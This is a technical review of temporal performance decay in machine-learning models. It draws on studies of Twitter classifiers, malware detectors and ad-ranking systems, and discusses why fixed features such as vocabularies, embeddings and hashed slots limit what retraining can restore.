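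| Task | Training period | Test period | Average loss without newer tweets | Share of refreshed set from test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | September 2013–March 2015 | Ten days in March 2015 | 4.5 points | 32% |
| Finding names and their types | September 2019–August 2020 | The following year | 2.4 points | 31% |
| Deciding what a name refers to | February 2020–August 2021 | August–November 2021 | 1.7 points | 46% |
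| Classifying topics | September 2019–August 2020 | The following year | 0.8 points | 22% |
| Classifying sentiment | February 2014–December 2016 | 2018 | −0.1 points | 17% |

Performance fell consistently across models for the first three tasks but not for topics and sentiment. The length of the gap between the training and test periods does not explain this difference, since the hate-speech test period began the day after the training period ended, while a full year separated the two for sentiment.

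Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the difference to names and events. Many of the hate-speech tweets insulted contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, and some of the hardest names belonged to TV series new in 2021. On 15 hate-speech tweets and 44 tweets in the task of deciding what a name refers to, all 30 training runs gave the wrong answer with older data and the right one with refreshed data. Sentiment classification depends more on words like "love" and "upset", whose meanings change little from year to year.

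Label shift probably caused part of the loss on hate speech, because the older training data also contained a smaller share of hateful tweets. When the researchers gave both training sets the same share, the average relative gain from newer tweets fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. In the refreshed sentiment data, only about one in six tweets came from the test period, so a small effect of age on sentiment classification could have gone unnoticed.

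Some of the ten models had unlabeled tweets from the test period in their pretraining data, but this did not protect them. Refreshed labels improved their scores about as much as the other models' at finding names (3.5% against 3.8%) and at deciding what a name refers to (2.1% against 1.9%). On topics, they gained more than the other models (2.0% against 0.6%). One explanation is that a model can learn from unlabeled text that a new show exists, but needs labeled examples to learn how people judge posts about it.

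Recent pretraining data may still help with some subjects. In the time split of Antypas and colleagues, a model pretrained on tweets through 2021 had an F1 of 35.4 for arts and culture, compared with 21.3 for one whose data ended in 2019. But its average over all topics was only 1.6 points higher, and it had learned from more tweets.

### What the 91% figure means

The often repeated figure that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common kinds of model on each of 32 datasets, making 128 combinations. The models were a linear model, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. The datasets covered departure delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

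They simulated 20,000 deployments. In each, a model learned from one year of data ending on a random date t₀ and then made predictions for a period dT days later. The measure of aging was the ratio

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes. A ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled since training. The 91% is the share of the 128 combinations in which the researchers observed degradation, or about 116 of them. They do not state how large or lasting a rise had to be to count. In a separate analysis they treat a model as accurate while the ratio stays below 2, but they do not link this limit to the 91%.

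The figure does not mean that 91% of the models became useless, or that 91% of models in service are getting worse. Flight delays and stock prices make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and a storm or a market crash can affect many airports or stocks at once, so the 128 combinations are far from independent. The ratio also compares a model's error with its own earlier error, not with the error of a newly trained model on the same days. If a stock's price doubles, the same percentage error produces four times the squared error, even for a model trained the day before.

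On the same weather data, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network was accurate for about a year and then abruptly got worse. With other combinations of model and dataset, the typical error barely rose but the spread of errors widened, so the average error would have hidden the problem.

Such cases show that the choice of model strongly affects how much damage a given change in the data does. Vela and colleagues conclude from them that the true causes of aging lie in the models and not in the data, but this goes too far. A fixed model gives the same output for the same input, so if neither the inputs nor their relation to the outcome changed, its expected error would not change either. The researchers had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, but slower changes and shifts in the inputs could remain.

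### When opponents cause the shift

Malware changes partly in response to detectors, whereas fashions on Twitter change regardless of how well a classifier works. *Trident* (2026) describes how malware developers upload early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, see which detectors flag them, and alter the code until none do. Attackers can therefore keep testing their code against a detector trained at a fixed date.

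Random splits are especially misleading here because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A detector trained on one member of a family may recognize many of the others, including some created after the date the detector is supposed to represent. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) removed this advantage by training detectors on Android apps from 2014 and testing them month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018. They also kept malware at about 10% of their 259,230 apps, close to estimates of its real share. With these corrections, well-known detectors performed up to 50% worse. That figure combines the effects of time and the more realistic share of malware. Drift was weaker for malicious Windows programs and PDF files.

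To compare detectors that decline at different speeds, the original *TESSERACT* (2018) introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is a detector's score in month k, such as its F1, then over N months

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2,

with the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1. A detector with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. So does one that scores 0.7 every month, which is why the monthly curve is still worth plotting.

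*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. A detector based on gradient-boosted trees, using features such as the permissions an app requests, had an average F1 of 91.6 with a random split. On later years, its average F1 fell to 40.3 for shorter gaps between training and testing and 35.7 for longer ones. The results varied greatly, with a standard deviation of about 32 points for the shorter gaps.

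Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks malicious apps above harmless ones, fell much less, from 98.4% to 82.3% and 84.0%, so the detector could still rank apps fairly well. F1 also depends on the score cutoff for raising an alarm and on the share of apps that are malicious, so a cutoff that no longer suits the data may explain part of the drop in F1. Choosing a new cutoff usually takes far fewer labels than training a new detector.

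Attackers caused only part of the remaining loss. Android and its harmless apps also changed over those years, and the detector could recognize only the permissions and other items that appeared in its 2013 training data.

### Gradual, sudden, seasonal and absent decay

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) divides concept drift into four commonly used types: sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring. These terms describe changes in the data, but how a model's performance declines also depends on what the model relies on and what its training data covered.

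Decay tends to be gradual when many small changes add up. Suppose the share of posts with hashtags new to the engagement classifier grows by 2 percentage points each week, and the classifier's excess loss on those posts is 0.10. Its overall excess loss then rises by 0.002 a week, reaching 0.01 after five weeks. The smooth curves in Thomas and colleagues' grids fit this pattern, since each year of web text averages over a vast number of subjects.

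A model's performance can drop suddenly when one event, such as an election or a disaster, affects many inputs at once. It can also drop suddenly when a slow change passes a limit of the model. For example, a random forest predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so it can't predict a stock price above the highest one in that data. It may work well until the price passes that peak, but after that its error grows as the price rises.

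Seasonal decay occurs when the training data covers only part of a cycle. Vela and colleagues trained the same neural network once on a full year of weather data and once on three months. With three months of data, its errors followed a much more regular yearly cycle, with higher peaks. A model trained only on summer days will do badly in winter and recover the next summer without retraining. A test that ended in winter would make the decline look permanent. Errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waits also followed a yearly cycle, even though the delays and waits showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

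Performance may not fall when the useful cues stay the same. In the topic test of Antypas and colleagues, the model pretrained on tweets up to 2019 had an F1 of 39.1 for arts and culture with a random split but only 21.3 with a time split. For business it did slightly better with the time split, 58.6 against 55.3, and for sports it scored about 95 with both. The athletes change, but posts about sports probably keep using words like "game" and "season".

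The drop in performance on the same tweets also depended on how the model represented words. The pretrained model's average F1 was 2.4 points lower with the time split than with the random one. The average F1 of a simpler classifier that only registered which words a tweet contained was 11 points lower, falling from 41.5 to 30.5. This kind of classifier has a separate input for each word in its vocabulary, so it ignores new words that appear later.

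## Why fixed features limit what retraining can restore

Retraining would not help the word-counting classifier with new words if engineers kept its original vocabulary. Even if they retrained it on thousands of tweets about a new TV series, its word counts would still leave out the name of the series. Any fixed feature can limit retraining in this way, though some limit it more than others.

### How fixed features age

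A list of known items becomes outdated as new items appear. Retraining can teach the engagement classifier how often users engage with posts whose hashtags are missing from the January list, but not which of those hashtags are popular.

An embedding goes stale when a word's meaning changes but its vector stays the same. Shiebler and colleagues found such changes when they compared word embeddings trained on tweets from different years. They used the skip-gram method, which learns a word's vector by using it to predict nearby words. The relationships between words changed, and these are the right thing to compare because each training run uses its own coordinate system, so the raw numbers from two runs don't match. However, they show only a few clear examples and don't report how many words changed or how much performance a model loses by using old vectors.

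Suppose the January embedding places #eagles close to #owls and #herons. In autumn, when #eagles mostly marks football posts, a retrained predictor can learn that users now engage less with posts in that part of the embedding space. But this also lowers its estimates for #owls and #herons, which have nearly the same vectors and are still about birds. The predictor could learn an exception for #eagles only if it were flexible and had many examples.

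Feature hashing needs no list, because a fixed formula assigns every hashtag, old or new, to one of a limited number of slots. Shiebler and colleagues write that Twitter's teams had to rely on this technique, and on sorting numbers into bins, because their data was so sparse. Its drawback is that different items can land in the same slot. In *Multi-Faceted Large Embedding Tables for Pinterest Ads Ranking*, Su, Bai and colleagues (2025) call managing these collisions a key challenge when there are more items than slots.

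As hashtags come and go, a slot that mostly stood for #election in January may mostly stand for #recipe in June. If the predictor has one weight per slot, retraining on June's posts corrects the weight. But if the slot holds a frozen embedding, #recipe gets the vector that the system learned for #election. If both hashtags are popular in June, the predictor can't use the slot to distinguish them, however often the team retrains it.

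Bin edges become outdated when the values drift past them. Suppose the highest of 50 bins for follower counts held 2% of authors in January and holds 15% in June. The predictor then cannot distinguish those authors by follower count, although some may have a hundred times as many followers as others.

Whether an outdated average matters depends on how the system uses it. If the system subtracts January's average post length from the length of each new post, a retrained linear predictor can cancel the error by adjusting its constant term. But if a feature is the author's average engagement rate in January, retraining can only reduce that feature's weight, because it can't supply the author's rate in June.

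A model's set of possible outputs can be fixed too. A classifier that picks hashtags from a list can't suggest one that isn't on the list, even if its features describe the post perfectly.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

The limit on retraining can be written as an equation. Let φ be the function that turns a raw post x into features, and let h be the predictor that turns those features into a probability. The whole model is h∘φ, which means φ followed by h. Its average loss on posts from period t is

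R(h∘φ,t) = R*(t) + [R*(φ,t) − R*(t)] + [R(h∘φ,t) − R*(φ,t)].

R*(t) is the unavoidable loss, the lowest average loss any model could reach in period t given the whole raw post. R*(φ,t) is the lowest loss a predictor of the type in use could reach in period t if it saw only the features, even with unlimited training data from that period.

The first bracket is the feature gap, the loss from using φ(x) instead of x. It can't be negative, because any predictor that uses the features can also be computed from the raw post. The second bracket is the predictor gap, the loss from using the actual h instead of the best predictor for these features.

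The equation is trivially true because the added terms cancel, but it is useful because it shows what retraining can change. Retraining replaces h and leaves φ fixed. Since R*(t) and R*(φ,t) don't depend on h, retraining can shrink only the predictor gap. The feature gap can grow even when φ stays the same, because the posts change.

Neither gap is due to age alone. The January list grouped rare hashtags together when it was made, so the feature gap was above zero from the start. The part of the feature gap due to age is R*(φ_old,t) − R*(φ_new,t), where φ_new uses a list made from current posts. A newly trained predictor also leaves some predictor gap, because it learns from a limited number of examples. If the team keeps an old list of output labels, R*(φ,t) must be the lowest loss among predictors restricted to those labels, so retraining can't remove the loss caused by the old labels either.

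Nobody can calculate the two lowest losses exactly, but a team can estimate the effect of age by comparing real models. In the earlier example of the January model in June, retraining removed 0.05 of loss, which was predictor gap. The remaining 0.03 was feature gap, which lasted until someone rebuilt the hashtag list.

A more extreme example shows how large the feature gap can be. Suppose half of all posts carry one of two equally common new hashtags, A or B. Users engage with 90% of posts with A and 10% of posts with B, and nothing else in these posts helps to predict engagement. In January, users engaged with 20% of posts with unknown hashtags, so the old predictor gives each of these posts a 20% probability of engagement.

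| System | Output for posts with A or B | Error rate on these posts | Log loss on these posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list, old predictor | 20% for all | 50% | 0.916 |
| Old list, retrained predictor | 50% for all | 50% | 0.693 |
| New list, retrained predictor | 90% for A, 10% for B | 10% | 0.325 |

On these posts, the unavoidable loss is 0.325, the feature gap is 0.368 and the predictor gap is 0.223, for a total of 0.916. Retraining removes the predictor gap by correcting the average probability. But even hourly retraining would leave the error rate at 50%, because half of the posts with an unknown hashtag are positive and the predictor has no feature that distinguishes them from the others. Adding A and B to the list reduces the error rate to 10%.

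The damage depends on which items the feature merges. If A appeared in 90% of these posts and B in 10%, a predictor that labeled them all positive would be wrong on 18%, not far above the 10% it could reach by distinguishing the two hashtags. If users engaged equally with both hashtags, merging them would not increase the error. The predictor may also be able to infer the hashtag from the words of the post, which would narrow the gap.

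### Hashtag prediction with a frozen encoder

Mireshghallah and colleagues used hashtag prediction on tweets to test which parts of a model have to be updated. They collected 7.13 million tweets from 2021, keeping only those with at least one of the 10,000 most frequent hashtags of the week. The average tweet had 2.9 hashtags, and about half of the hashtags in use were new after four to five months. They divided the year into 12 four-week blocks, training on the first three weeks of each block and testing on the fourth.

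All three of their models start from BART, a pretrained language model. One is a classifier that chooses from the 16,886 hashtags in its first three weeks of training data. Another generates hashtags piece by piece, so it can in principle produce one that was not in its training data.

The remaining model uses nearest-neighbor search. It takes the encoder of the classifier trained on the first three weeks, which is the part that turns a tweet into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and freezes it for the rest of the year. The system then works as follows:

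1. The frozen encoder turns each tweet from a three-week training period into an embedding, and the system stores it with the tweet's hashtag. A tweet with four hashtags gets four entries.
2. When a new tweet arrives, the same encoder turns it into an embedding.
3. The system finds the stored entries with the closest embeddings.
4. It counts the hashtags among these entries and suggests the most common ones.

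In the equation, φ is the encoder and h is the search together with its stored examples. Replacing those examples with newer ones updates h, as retraining would, without changing any weights.

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared the models in three setups. In the first, the training and test tweets came from the same weeks, so there was no time gap. In the unadapted setup, each model used data only from the first three weeks of the year and was tested on weeks up to week 48. In the adapted setup, each model used data from the three weeks just before the test week. They measured recall at 5, the percentage of a tweet's actual hashtags that appear among the model's five suggestions.

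| Model | No time gap | Unadapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 39.87 | 14.79 | 23.25 |
| Model that writes hashtags | 34.36 | 15.97 | 23.49 |
| Nearest-neighbor search with frozen encoder | 39.54 | 18.45 | 26.21 |

Retraining the classifier raised its recall by 8.5 points, about a third of the difference from its score with no time gap between training and test tweets. Fixed features can't explain the rest, because retraining updated every part of the classifier, including its encoder and list of labels. A more likely reason is that the test with no time gap is too easy, because its training and test tweets cover the same events.

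Replacing only the stored examples in nearest-neighbor search gained 7.8 points, nearly as much as the classifier gained from retraining all its parts, and the search reached a higher score. Updating the search also takes much less computation, because it only requires encoding and indexing the recent tweets, whereas retraining the classifier took about a week on one A100, a powerful graphics processor.

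Mireshghallah and colleagues report that their method improved recall by 64% over the best static model. That figure compares the search with fresh examples (26.21) to the hashtag-writing model without retraining (15.97). The search leads by about 12% when both have recent data and by about 16% when neither does.

The fixed list of labels explains only part of the decline. The hashtag-writing model has no such list, yet without adaptation its recall was only 1.2 points higher than the classifier's. The ability to write a new hashtag helps little if the model has never seen how people use it. With fresh examples, the search found on average 19% of the hashtags that were absent from the first three weeks of the year. It could not have suggested any of these from the original store.

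*Simple Temporal Adaptation to Changing Label Sets* (Mireshghallah, Vogler and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up version of the study, argues that the part of the classifier that chooses the labels had become outdated but the encoder had not. The unadapted classifier and the search with fresh examples used the same encoder, yet the classifier's performance declined over the year while the search's stayed about the same.

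This is good evidence that a frozen encoder can remain useful for a year, but it doesn't show that freezing the encoder did no harm. If the later weeks were easier, the score could have stayed steady while the excess loss grew. None of the experiments tested this directly by running the same search with an encoder retrained on recent tweets.

The researchers did compare three different encoders, all within the same search method:

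| Encoder | No time gap | Old examples | Fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the classifier | 39.54 | 18.45 | 26.21 |
| From the hashtag-writing model | 35.21 | 10.35 | 19.64 |
| BERTweet, pretrained on tweets from 2012 to 2019 | 33.07 | 7.55 | 15.46 |

These are the recall-at-5 figures, which are the same in both versions of the study. In the 2022 version, some of the recall-at-1 figures are in the wrong columns.

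Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that BERTweet did worst because its data was out of date, and that an encoder might need an update about once a year. The comparison is weak evidence for either point, because BERTweet was older and also had no training in predicting hashtags. The encoder from the hashtag-writing model had such training, presumably on the same three weeks of data as the classifier's encoder, but scored 6.6 points lower than that encoder with fresh examples. The task an encoder was trained on clearly matters, so BERTweet's low score can't be attributed to its age.

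### Separating feature age from predictor age

Shiebler and colleagues argue that fixed features go stale and harm performance, but their experiments test whether adding embeddings to a model helps. In predicting which accounts new users would follow, adding one embedding raised the model's improvement over a naive predictor from 24.84% to 27.56%, and adding another raised it to 27.88%. In predicting clicks on tweets sent by email, user embeddings raised the average AUC from 0.9341 to 0.9345. These results show that embeddings carry useful information, but not how quickly it goes out of date. To measure how much an old feature harms performance, an experiment would have to change the feature's age while keeping the predictor's training data the same, which theirs did not do.

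Su and colleagues at Pinterest pretrained large embedding tables on records of which users had interacted with which posts, then added the tables to the model that predicts clicks on ads. They always trained the click model on the same later period, such as April to June, but ended the pretraining data either just before that period, three months earlier or six months earlier.

| Gap between pretraining data and later training data | Gain in AUC from the pretrained table |
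|---|---|
| None | 0.09% |
| 3 months | 0.04% |
| 6 months | 0.00% |

Training the click model on recent data did not make up for an old embedding table, and after six months the benefit of pretraining was gone. Su and colleagues give no margins of error for the gains, which are small because the model already had many other features, including other embeddings. The tables also weren't strictly fixed, because training the click model adjusted them. When the researchers froze a table with no time gap, AUC fell by 0.01%. Because even a fresh table didn't help this model when frozen, the experiment can't show how quickly a useful frozen table would age.

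*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Russian internet company Yandex, distinguishes the age of a feature from the age of the model that computes it. A large encoder turns a user's long history of searches and clicks into an embedding, which the system stores and later uses to rank ads for that user. An embedding computed yesterday can come from an encoder that is months old, while a stored embedding from a new encoder may miss the user's last few days of activity.

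Ovchinnikov and colleagues measured how much the system reduced the ad ranker's log loss per click. On desktop search ads, the deployed system reduced it by 11.7 percentage points. Five-day-old embeddings shrank that gain by 0.38 points, and a six-month-old encoder shrank it by 3.40 points. They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than frequent updates of the stored embeddings.

This holds for the ages they tested, but the two periods are very different in length. The drop was about 0.08 points per day of age for the old embeddings and only about 0.02 for the old encoder. The system also has a smaller model that reads each user's latest activity at the moment of the request. It makes up for some of what an old embedding misses, so stale embeddings would probably do more damage without it. Ovchinnikov and colleagues do not say whether they refitted the ranker to the old encoder's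 output, so the 3.40 points may include some predictor gap.

Refreshing a feature doesn't always help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling*, tested this on search ranking at the online marketplace Shopee. They pretrained an encoder on two weeks of shopping behavior, then trained the ranking part on each new day's data for two more weeks. They compared giving the encoder no further pretraining with continuing its pretraining every day. Daily pretraining raised the AUC for clicks from 0.7835 to only 0.7841 when the ranking task could not change the item embeddings, and lowered it from 0.7852 to 0.7837 when the ranking task could change all the weights.

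Wang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between pretraining and the ranking task. Pretraining teaches the encoder which items tend to follow one another in a user's history, while the ranking task teaches it to separate items that users click from those they ignore. When both adjust the same weights, each partly reverses the other's changes. A design that gives them separate weights reached 0.7867 with daily refreshing.

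Two weeks is a short time for a feature to age. Over 90 days, the version with frozen embeddings gradually fell further behind the design with separate weights, which kept its advantage. Part of that advantage comes from the design itself, which Wang and colleagues did not test with a frozen encoder. But the design stayed the same throughout, so the gap probably widened because the frozen embeddings aged.

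Another experiment froze each part of a model in turn. *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) studies models that process a signal as it arrives and decide when there is enough of it to classify. As the signals changed, updating both the encoder and the part that makes the decision worked best in most cases. Freezing the encoder did less harm when the change was abrupt. In one such case, the pattern needed for classification kept its shape and only moved to a different time, so the old encoder could still represent it and the decision part could learn when to expect it. The feature gap in the equation had therefore hardly grown.

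### Frozen language and image encoders

Many teams now freeze a large pretrained encoder and train only a small predictor on its output. The encoder is then a fixed feature, though a much richer one than a list of hashtags. It can break a new word into familiar pieces and use the rest of the sentence as context, so the new word doesn't just become "unknown".

Holzinger and Colletti compared models with frozen encoders to models that learned more of the task from its own data. The best convolutional networks, which learn to recognize local details of an image, judged the sex of people in American yearbook portraits with about 93% accuracy on the period they had trained on, but lost nearly 14 points on later years. Models with frozen encoders started lower but lost only 8 to 10 points. The pattern was similar for predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, but not for sorting scientific papers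 by subject, where most models lost about 3 points and two with frozen encoders lost 6.5 and 7.3.

The experiment varied the age of the predictor but not the age of the encoder, so the slower decline does not show that frozen encoders resist aging. The encoders had also learned from data much newer than many of the training periods. The portraits date from 1905 to 2013, and pretraining on web images exposes an encoder to modern hairstyles even if its predictor trains only on portraits up to 1950. Holzinger and Colletti make a similar point about the scientific papers, whose vocabulary the encoder had already learned. A company that freezes an encoder today lacks this advantage because the encoder can't have learned from next year's data.

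Freezing the encoder has worked poorly in other fields. *SEROA* (2026) tested three pretrained models that identify which online service a stream of encrypted network traffic belongs to. With a random split and all weights trainable, each scored above 90 on macro-F1, the average F1 over all services. With a time split, the scores fell to about 75, and freezing the encoder as well lowered them to between 20 and 50. Outdated features could explain this last drop, but so could encoders that were poorly suited to the task without further training. The paper does not report a test of frozen encoders on a random split, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

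A recent encoder is not enough either. Ushio and Camacho-Collados showed that models pretrained on recent data still gain from newer labeled examples, which reduce the predictor gap.

### Why teams leave features fixed

Retraining old features whenever the predictor is due for retraining can help recover lost performance, but it can take a lot of work when several models share an embedding. Each new training run can give the coordinates a different meaning, so a predictor fitted to the old embedding may not work well with the new one. Replacing φ without refitting h can therefore increase the predictor gap by more than it reduces the feature gap, making the system worse overall.

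Refitting the predictor requires training examples that contain the new embeddings. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) gives the example of an application that samples 10 million users a day and retrains its predictor daily on the past three months of data, which contain about 900 million user embeddings. If the team that supplies the embeddings also retrains its model from scratch every day, someone has to recompute all 900 million every day. Retraining the embedding model only once a month avoids most of this work, but the embeddings can then be a month out of date, even though the application retrains its predictor daily.

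## Keeping representations current

An embedding that many models share has to stay current without every team rebuilding it. In 2018 Twitter did this with an automatic pipeline that retrained embeddings on recent data and published each new version for the whole company. Shiebler and colleagues describe the system, and a Twitter blog post (2018) adds details of the individual steps.

### Twitter's embedding pipeline

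For word embeddings, the pipeline worked as follows:

1. It collected recent tweets, joined them into conversations, and selected the words, hashtags, usernames and links that were common enough to get an embedding.
2. It formed pairs of items that had appeared near each other.
3. It trained an embedding on these pairs.
4. It tested the embedding on a set of standard benchmarks.
5. It published the embedding and its scores in a shared feature store, where any team could use them.
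6. A scheduler started the process again at regular intervals.

Each run selects its items from scratch, so a hashtag coined since the last run can get its own vector. Old hashtags also get new vectors, based on how people use them now.

In step 3, each item has a vector a for when it is the center of a pair and a vector b for when it is the neighbor. For a pair of items i and j, training raises the value of

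log σ(aᵢ·bⱼ) + Σ log σ(−aᵢ·bₖ),

where the sum runs over a sample of other items k, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term grows when the vectors of i and j point in similar directions. The sum grows when the vector of i points away from those of the other items. If the recent tweets pair #eagles with "touchdown" instead of "nest", the hashtag ends up among football words.

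Teams need the benchmarks because an embedding has no accuracy of its own, and different teams use it for different purposes. For user embeddings, Twitter tested how well a simple model could predict users' age, gender and similar details, as well as the topics they chose at sign-up. It also checked whether users with similar vectors followed similar accounts. On the topic test, four user embeddings had AUCs between 0.626 and 0.813, so the choice of method mattered a great deal.

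### Folding in new users

People join Twitter between training runs, and an embedding trained last week has no vectors for them. Folding in gives them vectors without retraining.

It works with embeddings made by matrix factorization. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each popular account, where each cell holds the strength of the user's engagement with the account. The factorization approximates X as a product UV. Each row of U is a user's vector, each column of V is an account's vector, and the dot product of the two estimates the engagement.

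A new user has a row of engagements, x, but no vector. Folding in keeps V fixed and looks for the vector u that makes uV as close as possible to x. If the factorization is a singular value decomposition, X ≈ U\*ΣV\*ᵀ with V = Σ^(1/2)V\*ᵀ, the answer is

u = x V\* Σ^(−1/2).

Here Σ is a diagonal matrix holding the strength of each dimension, and the columns of V\* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The matrix V\*Σ^(−1/2) has one row per account, and the system can compute it in advance. To fold in a user, the system looks up the rows for the accounts the user engaged with, multiplies each row by the strength of that engagement, and adds the results.

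In this invented example there are four accounts and two dimensions, one for football and one for birds.

| Account | Account's vector | Row of the fold-in matrix | New user's likes | Estimated engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football A | (2, 0) | (0.25, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Football B | (2, 0) | (0.25, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Birds C | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| Birds D | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |

The new user's vector is 4 × (0.25, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.5) = (1, 1). The last column shows its dot product with each account vector. The system would therefore suggest Football B before Birds D, although the user has liked neither.

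Folding in is quick enough to run while a user waits, and Twitter could also apply it to hundreds of millions of users at once. It can work better than training on everyone. Shiebler and colleagues left the least active users out of training and folded them in afterwards. This improved predictions for both the folded-in users and the rest, because a few likes are a noisy signal of what someone wants, but performance fell again when too many users were left out.

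Folding in keeps users' vectors current, but not those of accounts. If an account became popular after the training run, the matrix has no row for it, and liking its posts adds nothing to a user's vector. For new posts, Twitter could average the vectors of the words in them, but this also fails for words that have no vector yet.

For new users who had not liked anything, Twitter found similar existing users, such as people in their address book or in the same area, and computed how well those users' vectors matched each account. Adding the results to the model that predicts follows raised its improvement over a naive predictor by 0.47 percentage points and its AUC by 0.004. Like the larger gains from whole embeddings, these figures measure the value of the extra features, not of keeping them fresh.

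### Updating a vocabulary

BERT, a widely used language model from Google, splits text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary and has one embedding for each. In *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (2021), Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues at Google measured how quickly such a vocabulary becomes outdated on Twitter. They compared the 40,000 most frequent items of each year from 2013 to 2019 and measured change as one minus the Jaccard similarity. The shares in the table are derived from their figures.

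| Type of item | Share of the 2013 list still on the 2014 list | Share of the 2013 list still on the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 90% | 77% |
| Word pieces | 89% | 76% |
| Hashtags | 58% | 36% |

Word pieces usually cover new words. With the 2013 list, only 0.54% of the 2014 text was out of vocabulary. But the pieces may carry little meaning. For example, the surname of the footballer Antoine Griezmann was split into "gr", "ie", "zman" and "n".

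Amba Hombaiah and colleagues measured the effect of an outdated vocabulary by training a model on 2017 tweets with the 2013 vocabulary. The model had to identify which of 16 country hashtags, such as #china or #usa, had been removed from a tweet. The old vocabulary lowered micro-F1, which is close to plain accuracy here, by 6.57%. Because the training tweets were from 2017 with either vocabulary, this is a fairly direct measure of the loss that remains when a model is retrained but one of its features is not updated.

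The list's contents can matter more than its age. When the researchers gave popular hashtags their own entries instead of splitting them up, the score on the same task rose from 0.314 to 0.561. A hashtag like #ItsComingHome, about winning the football World Cup, loses its meaning when the model reads it as three ordinary words. Keeping hashtags whole gave slightly worse results on another task, detecting offensive tweets, because few of those tweets contained useful hashtags.

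To update the vocabulary, the system builds a new list of word pieces from recent tweets. It keeps the current pieces that are also on the new list, drops the rest, and fills the empty places with the most frequent new pieces, so the size stays at 65,000. If the task needs whole hashtags, 15,000 of these places are for them, and the system updates them the same way. Pieces that stay keep their vectors, while new ones start with random vectors.

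The system then continues training the model on tweets from the new year, which teaches it the new pieces and updates old ones whose use has changed. In 2014, for example, #usa often appeared with #worldcup, and in 2017 with #maga. By the researchers' measure, about 66% of the 1,000 words that most often accompanied #usa changed between those years.

The table shows each model's results after the researchers trained it further on labeled tweets for the task. The scores are micro-F1 for country hashtags and AUC for offensive tweets.

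| Model | Country hashtags, 2014 | Country hashtags, 2017 | Offensive tweets, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the previous year | 0.124 | 0.418 | 0.623 |
| New model trained on the year of the task | 0.467 | 0.561 | 0.636 |
| Previous year's model, updated with a random sample of new tweets | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.772 |
| Previous year's model, updated with selected new tweets (best result) | 0.628 | 0.670 | 0.790 |

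The updated models did best on every task, and updating a model took 76.9% fewer training steps than building a new one. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues attribute the updated models' lead to their having learned from more tweets, 69 million compared with 45 million for the new models. The offensive-tweet results support that explanation, because the 2018 and 2019 models were about equally good at that task, so newer data can hardly account for the large gain from updating.

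The score of 0.124 is also weak evidence about aging. A model that predicted the same hashtag for every tweet would get about the same micro-F1 and the same very low macro-F1 of 0.014, so the 2013 model had probably learned almost nothing from the labeled tweets. The researchers blame the unusually large change in vocabulary between 2013 and 2014, but that change was only about 3 to 6 percentage points larger than the one between 2016 and 2017.

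The experiment also had no model that continued training with its old vocabulary, so the table shows the benefit of the whole update. The test with the 2013 list remains the best evidence about the effect of the vocabulary alone.

### Codes that outlast the items

Replacing entries once a year is too slow for online advertising. In *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that half of the ads in Meta's system at a given time had been replaced by new ones after six days. They used a stable set of codes and assigned each new ad to existing codes instead of updating the list of items.

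Random hashing also needs no updating, but each slot mixes unrelated ads, and the mix changes as ads come and go. The problem is worst for ads with few views, because they provide too little data to correct the slot's vector. At Meta, the least-shown 94.4% of ads accounted for only a quarter of all views.

A Semantic ID is a short series of numbers that describes an ad's content. The system creates it as follows:

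1. A content model turns the ad's text, image or video into an embedding, which an encoder compresses into a shorter vector, z.
2. The system finds the vector closest to z in a codebook of 2,048 stored vectors. The position of that vector in the codebook is the first code, c₁.
3. It subtracts the stored vector from z and looks for the closest match to the remainder in a second codebook. This gives c₂.
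4. It repeats the step for each further code.

Single numbers can illustrate this in place of vectors. Suppose z is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10. The closest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second codebook contains −2, 0 and 2, the entry closest to 2.3 is 2, which leaves 0.3. The codes are therefore (2, 3), the positions of 5 and 2 in their codebooks. Each further code describes a finer detail. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the first code might stand for food, the first two for pizza, and all three for pizza ads in English.

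The ranking model must still turn these codes into a vector it can train. In the prefix scheme, every prefix of the code has its own row in the embedding table, and the model adds these rows. An ad with the codes (17, 402, 9) uses the rows for (17), (17, 402) and (17, 402, 9). When the advertiser replaces it with a similar ad with codes (17, 402, 88), the new ad shares two of its three rows and starts with what the model learned from the old one. If the table had rows only for complete codes, the two ads would have no rows in common.

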